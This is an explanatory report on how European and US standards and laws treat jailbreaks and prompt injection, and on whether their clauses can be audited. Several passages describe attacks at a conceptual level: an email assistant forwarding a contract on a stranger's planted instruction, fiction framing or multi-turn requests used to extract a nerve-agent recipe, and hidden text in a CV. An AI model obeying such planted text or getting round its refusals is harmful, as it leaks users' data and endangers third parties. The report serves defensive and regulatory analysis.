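# Jailbreak and prompt-injection requirements in generative AI standards: what must be tested, which controls are required, and whether either can be audited

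## What are jailbreaks and prompt injection, and what makes a requirement auditable?

A jailbreak is an input a user gives a generative AI model to make it produce output that its safety rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Both exploit large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, which take in text and continue it. Legislators, standards bodies and certifiers now ask the companies that make or run these systems to resist such attacks. The value of these requirements depends on whether anyone can check that they are met. If two competent auditors examine the same system against the same clause and reach opposite verdicts, the clause has not established whether the system complies.

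### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets a chatbot to break rules set by its developer or operator. For example, a public chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, then supply the steps once the user recasts the request as a scene in a novel or spreads it over a dozen harmless-looking turns. The people at risk here are outside the conversation.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to a mailbox and a file store to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage telling the assistant to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. The assistant forwards it, and the employee sees only the summary. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The stranger never had an account on the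 assistant, and the victim is the employee, who did nothing wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar case of an email assistant that forwards mail to an attacker, and notes that the party harmed is often the system's user.

The nerve agent recipe is bad in itself, and a reader who knows the rules can recognise it from the text alone. Forwarding a contract is something the assistant should usually do. It is wrong here only because nobody with authority asked for it, so a judge who sees the action without its history can't tell that it was wrong. Jailbreaks therefore mostly raise questions about a model's output, while prompt injection often raises questions about a system's actions.

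"Often" is needed because there are exceptions in both directions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. That injection changes an output without triggering a tool. A user can also inject directly, by typing text that overrides the instructions of a shop's AI assistant and makes it run a database query the shop never meant to allow. If the user overrides the instructions to get forbidden content, the text is both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

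### Official lists sort the two differently

That overlap has produced several incompatible classifications. Vassilev and colleagues class every attack by a system's main user as a "direct prompting attack" and treat jailbreaks as a subset. They cover indirect prompt injection in a separate section, but list jailbreaking there too, as a technique that an outsider can plant in a document. An earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in a note on *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification.

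Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and uses it only for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. His post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) distinguishes the two, and the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions.

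OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose lists of software weaknesses many security teams use, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 entry on the subject, as the tutorial site Real Python points out. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description was narrower and tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, while the later version separates direct from indirect injection more clearly.

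ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, has separate entries for *LLM Prompt Injection* and *LLM Jailbreak*. The jailbreak entry is broader than most definitions because it includes altering a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An auditor who took that definition literally would have to examine what happens when someone retrains a freely downloadable model to stop refusing requests, which testing with adversarial prompts can't show.

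The network equipment company Cisco kept the two apart in the first version of its taxonomy and merged them nine months later. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that five researchers would probably label the hardest cases differently, and that detection software trained on such labels gets worse. Cisco still records where the input came from and which defences apply, one level down in the taxonomy. The terms may change again, since NIST (2026) published a draft successor to its own taxonomy on 9 November 2026. The draft centres on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

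A clause that requires "testing for prompt injection" covers jailbreaks under OWASP's wording but not under Willison's, so a company using Willison's definition could comply without ever asking its chatbot a forbidden question. Anyone checking compliance therefore needs the clause to define prompt injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection need separate tests. A jailbreak test needs a set of forbidden requests and a way to judge whether the reply fulfils them. An injection test needs a working system with tools, a harmless user task, instructions planted in something the system will read, and a way to check what the system then did. Vassilev and colleagues list different benchmarks for each, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for agents that hostile tool data can hijack. A model that refuses every request for a weapon recipe may still follow a planted instruction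 to forward a contract, because forwarding contracts is not forbidden. Conversely, an assistant that cannot send anything cannot forward the contract, but it may still provide the recipe.

### Why the model cannot simply tell instructions from data

SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks similar to prompt injection and has a good remedy. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own command, so the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so the database engine never interprets the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

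A language model offers no such separation. It breaks all its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and calculates what should come next. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets this out formally. Let *s* be the developer's trusted instructions and *u* the untrusted text. The model receives the two joined together, *x* = *s*‖*u*. One embedding function *E*, which assigns each token a vector of *d* numbers, handles both parts, so that

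*E*(*s*‖*u*) = *E*(*s*)‖*E*(*u*).

The model then maps this single row of vectors to probabilities over its possible next actions, such as writing a token or calling a tool. The word "forward" gets the same vector whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a stranger's email, and no built-in tag records where it came from.

Developers can also use softer signals, such as fencing off an email with markers, labelling it as untrusted, and training the model to give such text less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not "a hard security boundary". They make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model still reads the label and the hostile text in the same way, and well-chosen text can outweigh the label. Researchers are working on stronger separation, for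 example blocks of input that the model can read but that cannot authorise an action. The survey raises the concern that the labels will have no real effect.

Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it leads experienced developers to expect a similar fix, and there may never be one. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and so recommends limiting what it can do and accepting that some risk remains. If that risk is unacceptable for a system's security, David C suggests, a language model may be the wrong tool.

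Jailbreaks have a somewhat different cause. A model's safety rules are mostly behaviours learned in training, and Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways around them. One is to make a request in a language or encoding that the model learned to understand but did not learn to refuse in. The other is to write a prompt that makes the model's training to follow the user's instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

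No company can therefore show that it has met a clause that, read literally, orders it to "prevent" either attack. A usable requirement has to concern something observable, such as how often attacks succeed under stated conditions or what the system can do once an attack has succeeded.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network that turns input into output. The system is the product people use, which includes the model, the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the documents it can look up, its tools, its memory, and any filters and logs. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, runs the tool that the reply names, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Each result can bring injected text into the prompt.

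Usually one company trains a model and sells access to it, and hundreds of others build it into products. Vassilev and colleagues observe that weaknesses in the model can carry over into all of those products, and that each product can add weaknesses of its own. But a laboratory's injection test of the model alone is little evidence of how secure an email assistant with access to payroll files will be. A test of one product is also little evidence of how secure the model is, because the result depends on the product's controls. If two firms use the same model, but one lets its assistant send mail anywhere and the other allows only internal addresses, the same successful injection leaks a contract from the first and nothing from the second.

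Some controls exist only at the system level. A content filter checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. It is often a separate model that the operator can switch off. A tool permission list names the tools, data and actions an agent may use. Software outside the model enforces the list, so an email that manipulates the model cannot change those permissions.

### What binds, and what counts as evidence

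Requirements reach a company through several kinds of document. A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can punish a breach. A standard is a technical document that a standards body such as ISO or ETSI adopts by an agreed procedure. Following it is voluntary until a law, a contract or a customer requires it, which is often the case. A voluntary framework only offers advice, so strictly there is nothing to comply with. One example is the NIST taxonomy, which does not have "the force or effect of law", according to one of its footnotes. A certification scheme takes a set of requirements and adds rules for who may audit, what they must examine, who issues the certificate and when it expires. Showing that a product, system or organisation meets a standard's requirements is called conformity assessment, and either an outside body or the company itself may carry it out.

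In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can decline, sometimes on condition that it explains why. "May" gives permission. The strength of a requirement also depends on the action it calls for. "The provider shall consider the risk of prompt injection" is a requirement, but a company can meet it by holding a meeting and keeping minutes.

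Auditors can gather evidence in three ways, and a clause usually implies one of them. The first is to audit a process by reading test plans and incident records and interviewing the people responsible. This can show that a team attacked its own assistant before each release and fixed what it found, but not that the assistant no longer discloses contracts. The second is to inspect a configuration by checking the live system, for example to see whether the filter runs on outputs as well as inputs, or whether the permission list allows mail to outside addresses. These checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, and a second auditor will get the same ones. They are strong evidence about a permission list, but they show only that a filter is on, not how much it catches.

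Auditors can also test performance by attacking the system and recording the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches a defined goal. This test comes closest to measuring what the requirement is meant to achieve, but it is also the one on which two auditors can most easily get different results, because the rate depends on how good the attacks were. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck would find, and that a result may no longer hold once new attacks appear or the model changes.

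### Four questions for a clause

Whether a clause can produce the same verdict twice comes down to four questions. What system is tested? Against which attacker? By what procedure? With what pass criterion, meaning the stated result that separates compliance from non-compliance? Two invented clauses show the range. Here is a vague one:

> Providers shall take appropriate measures to protect AI systems against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

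And a precise one:

> Before each release, testers shall attack the email assistant by placing instructions in incoming email. They shall test the assistant as customers receive it, with every tool switched on. Testers shall know the assistant's filters and system prompt and may revise each attack up to 20 times. They shall cover the 300 scenarios in the annex and run the final attack for each scenario five times, from a fresh account. A scenario fails if, in any of the five runs, a file or message reaches an outside address that the user did not approve. The assistant passes if no more than three scenarios fail.

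| Question | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| What system is tested? | "AI systems", which could mean the bare model or the finished product | The email assistant as shipped, with all its tools |
| Against which attacker? | Anyone, with any knowledge and any amount of patience | An outsider who can send email, knows the defences and gets 20 revisions |
| By what procedure? | None | 300 set scenarios, five runs each, fresh accounts |
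| With what pass criterion? | "Appropriate" | At most three failed scenarios |

Two auditors can both read the vague clause correctly and reach opposite verdicts. One passes the company because it has a security policy and a working filter, while the other fails it after spending an afternoon on the product and extracting a contract from it.

Without the details in the precise clause, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same results. Suppose ten of the 300 scenarios each leak a file in one run out of five. Under the clause as written, those ten scenarios count as failures, and the assistant fails. If the clause had only set a limit of "1% of attacks", a second auditor could have counted runs instead of scenarios, found ten leaks in 1,500 runs, or about 0.7%, and passed the assistant.

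The clause still leaves some room for disagreement, because the testers write and revise the attacks, and a skilled team will succeed in scenarios where a less skilled one fails. Specifying the exact attacks would reduce that room, but a developer could then train the assistant against them, and the test would no longer involve an adaptive attack, which is one that somebody designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence it faces. The clause is also narrow, since it does not cover jailbreaks, injected instructions to delete files, or instructions that arrive through a shared calendar. An assistant that leaks in three scenarios out of 300 passes, although an attacker who found one of those three could send the same email to every customer.

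## What do European standards and the EU AI Act require?

A published European standard has a clause much like the invented vague one. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted EN 304 223, its baseline security standard for AI, on 8 December 2025. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires companies to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard is voluntary, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding law, with duties that are about as broad. Some of those duties already apply, but the main cybersecurity duty starts only in December 2027.

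### The ETSI standard, provision by provision

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a free 16-page document. It covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, and organizes 13 principles by stage of a system's life, from design to disposal. Most provisions address "Developers", who create or adapt a model or system, or "System Operators", who run one. A firm that builds and runs an email assistant for its own staff is both.

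The European Standard began as a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, which the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code first into a technical specification and then into the standard, where one definition still refers to "the voluntary Code". According to a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site, the government will now update its code to match the standard.

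ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. This definition includes both jailbreaks and instructions planted in emails, so provision 5.1.2-2 covers both. The provision is less clear about what "withstand" requires. It could mean that attacks must fail, in which case no language model conforms, or that the designers considered attacks and took some action against them, in which case nearly every product with a security team conforms. The rest of the standard favours the second reading, because provision 5.1.3-4 includes a warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

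Companies largely decide for themselves how much they have to do. Under 5.1.3-1, developers and operators must analyse threats and manage risks. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators must then apply controls to the risks they found, weighing factors such as cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Suppose one bank stops its email assistant from sending mail to outside addresses, while another using the same assistant decides that a block would get in the way of its sales staff and records that it accepts the risk. Both have followed 5.1.3-1.3. An auditor can check that the second bank did the analysis and that somebody with authority signed the decision, but has little basis for failing the bank over a bad decision.

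The rule on permissions is firmer. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data, 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to grant it only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. An auditor can check the mail server's settings to see what the assistant's account can do. If the product only summarises mail but its account can also send it, two auditors should agree that it fails. They may disagree about an assistant that the vendor describes as "handling correspondence", since the vendor's description determines which permissions count as needed. An assistant whose function requires sending mail outside the company satisfies the provision even if a stranger's email can cause it to send mail.

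No provision requires a content filter. ETSI defines "guardrails" as predefined constraints on a system's outputs and behaviour, but uses the term in only one provision, 5.2.4-1.1, which recommends that developers document them. The closest requirement is provision 5.2.1-4.1, under which companies "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model". ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content, but it is unclear whether "when designing the model" covers inputs that arrive after the design work ends, such as an email processed by a deployed system.

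Two binding provisions cover testing. Under 5.2.5-1, developers must ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Under 5.2.5-2, operators must run their own tests before deployment, with the developers' support. Neither specifies which attacks to test. On a literal reading, a vendor could satisfy 5.2.5-1 by scanning its web server for outdated software, without testing any hostile prompts. One auditor could accept that, while another could read the provision together with 5.1.2-2 and ask to see the adversarial tests.

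The more specific testing provisions are recommendations. Under 5.2.5-2.1, companies "should" use independent security testers with skills relevant to their systems, so a company that lets an assistant's own programmers test it still conforms. Under 5.2.5-4.1, developers "should" evaluate outputs to ensure that they do not give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This is the closest provision to a test for prompt injection. It would cover a customer who persuades a shop's assistant to run a database query, but not a stranger who sends the assistant instructions by email, because the stranger is neither an operator nor an end-user.

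Retesting is a recommendation too. Under 5.4.1-2, developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again, and ETSI does not define "major". Threat analysis has a stricter rule, since 5.1.3-1.1 makes it mandatory whenever a company adds or changes a setting. A company that connects its assistant to a shared calendar must therefore reconsider the threats but may skip the new tests. An auditor might object that an updated model is a newly released one, which would bring it back under 5.2.5-1. The "should" in 5.4.1-2 would then have little purpose, so the objection is hard to sustain. (For companies that want to check conformity all the time, ETSI (2026) has a separate specification, TS 104 008.)

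Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance checks and incident investigations. An auditor can confirm in minutes that logs exist, but 5.4.2-2 only recommends that operators analyse them for anomalies and breaches. It is also unclear what the logs must contain. If an email causes an assistant to forward a contract, the forwarding is a system action, but the email is input and might not be logged. The log would then show that the contract was sent but not why.

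The term "indirect prompt injection" appears once in the standard, in the introduction, where ETSI lists it among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. No provision mentions it, and the word "jailbreak" does not appear at all. The standard's examples of attacks that threat modelling should address are data poisoning, which corrupts training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about that data. The list opens with "such as", so a company can add prompt injection but is not required to. The standard also specifies no attacks to run, no metric such as an attack success rate, and no pass criterion.

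Provision 5.1.3-2 does not mention prompt injection but may matter a good deal for it. The provision requires developers to tell operators about any threat they find and cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. Prompt injection is such a threat if, as David C assesses, it may never have a complete fix. On that reading, the maker of an email assistant has to warn its customers that a message from outside could steer the assistant, and the customers have to warn their employees. Auditors could settle whether the warning exists by asking to see it.

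ETSI has reasons to keep its baseline general. The baseline covers fraud detectors as well as chatbots, so it cannot list every attack on each, and a list from 2025 would already be going out of date. Detail can go into companion documents, and ETSI is working on three.

The first, TR 104 128, is a guide that gives examples of how to implement the provisions and explains how they apply to different kinds of system, including open-source models. But EN 304 223 cites it only among references that "are not required for conformance", so a company can ignore any prompt-injection test the guide describes and still conform.

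The second, TS 104 216, matters more here because it is meant to explain how to evaluate systems against the standard's provisions, so a test procedure would belong there. It was still in development in January 2026, according to the notice on Wired-Gov, and it appears not to have been published as of early December. Until it is, each auditor has to decide what "tested" and "withstand" mean.

ETSI has also announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with "more prescriptive specifications for this domain where necessary". Its announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality risks and copyright. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are not listed by name, though a confidentiality chapter might cover an assistant that leaks a contract.

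### A European Standard without a legal presumption

The "EN" in EN 304 223 marks it as a European Standard, so national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. These obligations do not make it part of the AI Act.

Following a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity only if the standard is harmonised. Authorities then treat the company's product as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. For a standard to be harmonised, the European Commission must ask the standards bodies to write it in support of a particular law, and then publish a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal* once satisfied with the finished text.

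EN 304 223 has no such status. Its entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under the directives or regulations that the standard supports. A company can show an authority its EN 304 223 audit as evidence of good practice, but the authority does not have to presume anything from it. The standard does refer to the Act, for example by noting that its Developers can be "AI providers" under the Act, but this only helps readers match the terms.

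### Which duties in the AI Act apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the application of Article 15 but leaves the wording of Articles 15 and 55 unchanged. It also adds a prohibition that depends on how well a system resists misuse.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
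|---|---|---|
| Article 55: adversarial testing and risk mitigation | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 5: no systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material without adequate safeguards | Providers of any AI system | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
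| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus cites the late supporting standards as a main reason for the delay. It also extends an exemption for older products. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, Article 15 applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Providers and auditors may well disagree over whether replacing its language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

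### Article 55 and the Code of Practice: jailbreaks of the largest models

A general-purpose model can serve many different tasks, as the models behind the main chatbots do. Under the Act, some of these models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

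This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act*. Article 101 on fines took effect a year later, so the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Adversarial testing is therefore a legal duty for these companies today, and having no record of it would be a clear breach. Article 55 does not specify which attacks to test, how much effort to make or what result is required. Its reference to "standardised protocols" assumes that such protocols exist. The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard.

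The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, which bind only the companies that sign. Signatories agree to assess at least four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The first covers a chatbot that supplies a nerve agent recipe to a user who frames the request as fiction, but none of the four covers an assistant that forwards a firm's contract to a stranger, even though that may be serious for the firm.

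Measure 5.1 of the Code requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations that can withstand adversarial pressure. The Code gives two examples of such pressure, jailbreaking and fine-tuning, which here means training a model further to remove its refusals. Possible mitigations include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it to users in stages.

An appendix to the Code requires evaluators to draw out of the model what a capable wrongdoer would, using methods that are at least state of the art, and to give the model the tools and surrounding software it will have in real use. When they test a safeguard, they must find out whether it works as planned and how someone could get round it. The Code also generally expects outside evaluators to take part, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or the provider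 has searched and found nobody qualified. This is stricter than ETSI's "should" on independent testers.

So the Code specifies fairly well which attacker to test against. An auditor could reject an evaluation in which a tester asked for weapon recipes directly and stopped at the first refusal, since a real wrongdoer would keep trying. But under Commitment 4, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then judges whether its model meets them. Two companies' filters might each let through 2% of expert jailbreak attempts on weapons questions. If one company had decided in advance that this rate is tolerable with a monitoring team in place, and the other had decided that it is not, both could be keeping their commitments, though only the first would release its model.

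Some of the Code's wording has already needed official interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines only Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides that responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets the measure by its literal meaning, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a detailed checklist. The phrase "robust enough" probably needs even more explanation than the assignment of responsibility does.

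Signing the Code also brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the Omnibus, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission must publish that assessment.

### A new ban that turns on whether safeguards hold

The AI Act gained a ninth prohibition on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "nudification" apps as the typical case.

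The ban also covers general image generators that were not built to produce the forbidden content. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider may not put such a system on the market if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report. In practice this is a binding requirement for resistance to jailbreaks, limited to two kinds of content. It applies to systems of any size, which Article 55 does not, and it already applies, while Article 15 does not yet.

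Recital 12 of the Omnibus gives refusal training, runtime prompt guardrails, and content classification and filtering as examples of safeguards. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. Providers must account for misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards that require no significant technical modification. This covers a user who rewords a request, but probably not one who retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals.

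This gives an auditor more to work with than 5.1.2-2 does, because it identifies the forbidden output and roughly defines the attacker. But it does not specify a test procedure, so the result can depend on the one the tester chooses. If a certain rewording gets past an image generator's filter once in every 50 attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failures (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82) and may conclude that the safeguard is reliable. A tester who tries it 200 times will see about four failures and may call the outcome reproducible. The Act does not specify how many attempts are enough, or whether one success in 50 counts as "sufficiently reduced".

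The duty to correct reported misuse is easier to check. If users reported a jailbreak in March and it still works in June, an auditor can confirm this by reading the reports in the company's inbox and running a single test.

Testing for child sexual abuse material is also difficult because the tester may have to produce something illegal. Recital 13 states that the prohibition should not prevent red teaming and evaluation to check compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who handle such material for legitimate reasons. How far a tester can go may therefore depend on the country where the test takes place.

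### Article 15: injection into high-risk systems

David C's example of prompt injection, in which a job candidate hides instructions in a CV, involves a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software among the Act's high-risk uses, along with exam scoring and credit scoring. An ordinary email assistant is not on the list, regardless of which files it can access.

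Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

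Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection among the five, but it readily covers this case, because the candidate's hidden text is an input designed to cause a mistake and the candidate is a third party who alters the tool's output. Jailbreaks fit less well, because the person who jailbreaks a system is usually a user who is allowed to type into it. Paragraph 5 does not settle whether such a user is an "unauthorised third party". One auditor could decide that the user is not and leave jailbreaks out of the assessment, while another could answer that users are authorised to use the system but not to subvert it.

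Two neighbouring articles bring the Act closer to a measurable requirement. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Article 13 requires them to state, in the instructions for use, the level of cybersecurity against which they tested the system. A maker of recruitment software could comply by declaring beforehand that hidden instructions may change the ranking in no more than 1% of 500 test CVs, running the test, and reporting the result in the instructions. Two auditors who compared that result with the threshold would reach the same answer. But the provider chooses both the attacks and the threshold, which need only suit the system's purpose, so a rival that set its limit at 10%, or used cruder hidden instructions, could also pass.

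In most cases, no outsider will assess the product before it goes on sale. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Makers of recruitment tools, for example, assess their own products. A requirement in the Omnibus is meant to ensure that notified bodies know the technology: they now have to state which types of AI they are applying to assess. The official list of types has one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI".

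A high-risk AI system can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including most software and connected devices. Under a paragraph that the Omnibus adds to Article 42, a system counts as meeting the Article 15 requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies the conditions in that law's Article 12. The legislators copied this existing rule into the AI Act to make it more visible. The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore determine how thoroughly some providers test for prompt injection. The first of those standards appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

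### The planned harmonised standard, prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards for most fields outside telecommunications, are drafting a standard at the Commission's request that should make Article 15(5) concrete. The May 2026 draft is titled *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282). Its stated objective is to support Article 15(5), and an annex maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. If the Commission publishes a reference to the final version in the *Official Journal*, following it will bring the presumption of conformity that EN 304 223 lacks.

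Unlike ETSI's standard, the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. In each, the attacker aims to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". That wording would cover most jailbreaks if a user can count as an attacker. But the introduction repeats the Act's phrase about unauthorised third parties, so it remains unclear whether a user can.

The definitions also overlap, because the draft extends data poisoning to data that a system retrieves while running. A malicious document in a company's file store could therefore count as either indirect prompt injection or data poisoning, and an auditor might look for different measures depending on the label.

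The draft's table of contents lists a three-page clause on data poisoning, with separate parts for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. Clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", takes up about a page and has no subdivisions. That is little space for the attacks that most concern makers of chatbots and agents, unless the general clauses on adversarial attacks cover much of the subject.

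The draft goes further than ETSI's standard on testing. Clause 11 has headings for the events that trigger new tests, choosing relevant attacks, designing and running a test, red teaming, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Clause 11.9 is titled "Acceptance criteria", but it shares page 39 with the headings of two other testing clauses and the start of the next chapter, so it can hardly contain a threshold for each type of attack. There would be room for a short rule that providers must set and justify their own criteria.

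According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria to enable decisions" on whether a given measure achieves its goal. If the clauses do provide them, two auditors will be able to apply the same criteria. But one of the draft's guiding principles allows a provider to use an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This makes the assessment less objective, because the auditor then has to judge an argument, and competent people disagree more over arguments than over measurements. Another principle rules out any guarantee against all attacks, which is realistic.

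DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment on the text. No result or final version appears to be public yet. A European standard normally goes through a formal vote after the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that AI standards can skip this vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition could therefore keep its single page on generative AI unchanged, even if reviewers objected during the enquiry that one page is too little.

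## What do United States agencies ask for?

Most official US guidance on jailbreaks and prompt injection comes from NIST, which publishes technical standards and measurement methods but does not regulate AI companies. Its AI guidance is voluntary, so a company can skip testing its chatbot for either attack without breaking a NIST rule.

A contract or another rule can make NIST guidance binding. For example, a bank that buys an email assistant can require the vendor to follow a NIST document, but the vendor's obligations will be only as specific as that document. Federal agencies must protect their own systems with controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, so AI guidance that NIST attaches to this catalogue is more likely to be binding.

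### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) has the most detailed suggestions on testing. It describes 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions to manage them. NIST wrote the Profile under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this made little difference to the Profile because its use was always voluntary.

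The Profile sorts its 12 risks mainly by harm rather than by attack, so neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection is among them. A jailbreak that produces a nerve agent recipe comes under the risk about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant forward a contract to a stranger is harder to place. It fits best under "Information Security", but the short definition of that risk mentions threats to a system's availability and to "training data, code, or model weights", not to a customer's files.

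The attacks do appear in the suggested actions. Each action has a code that begins with one of the framework's four functions: govern (GV), map (MP), measure (MS) or manage (MG). Four of them matter most here:

| Action | What a company would do | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system to assess its resilience to attacks, with prompt injection as one example | Which injections to try, where to plant them, and how skilled the attacker is |
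| MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate whether people can get round the safety measures | How often, and how hard the evaluators try |
| MS-2.7-009 | Regularly verify that security measures remain effective | What counts as effective |
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and use them to decide whether to deploy | The thresholds |

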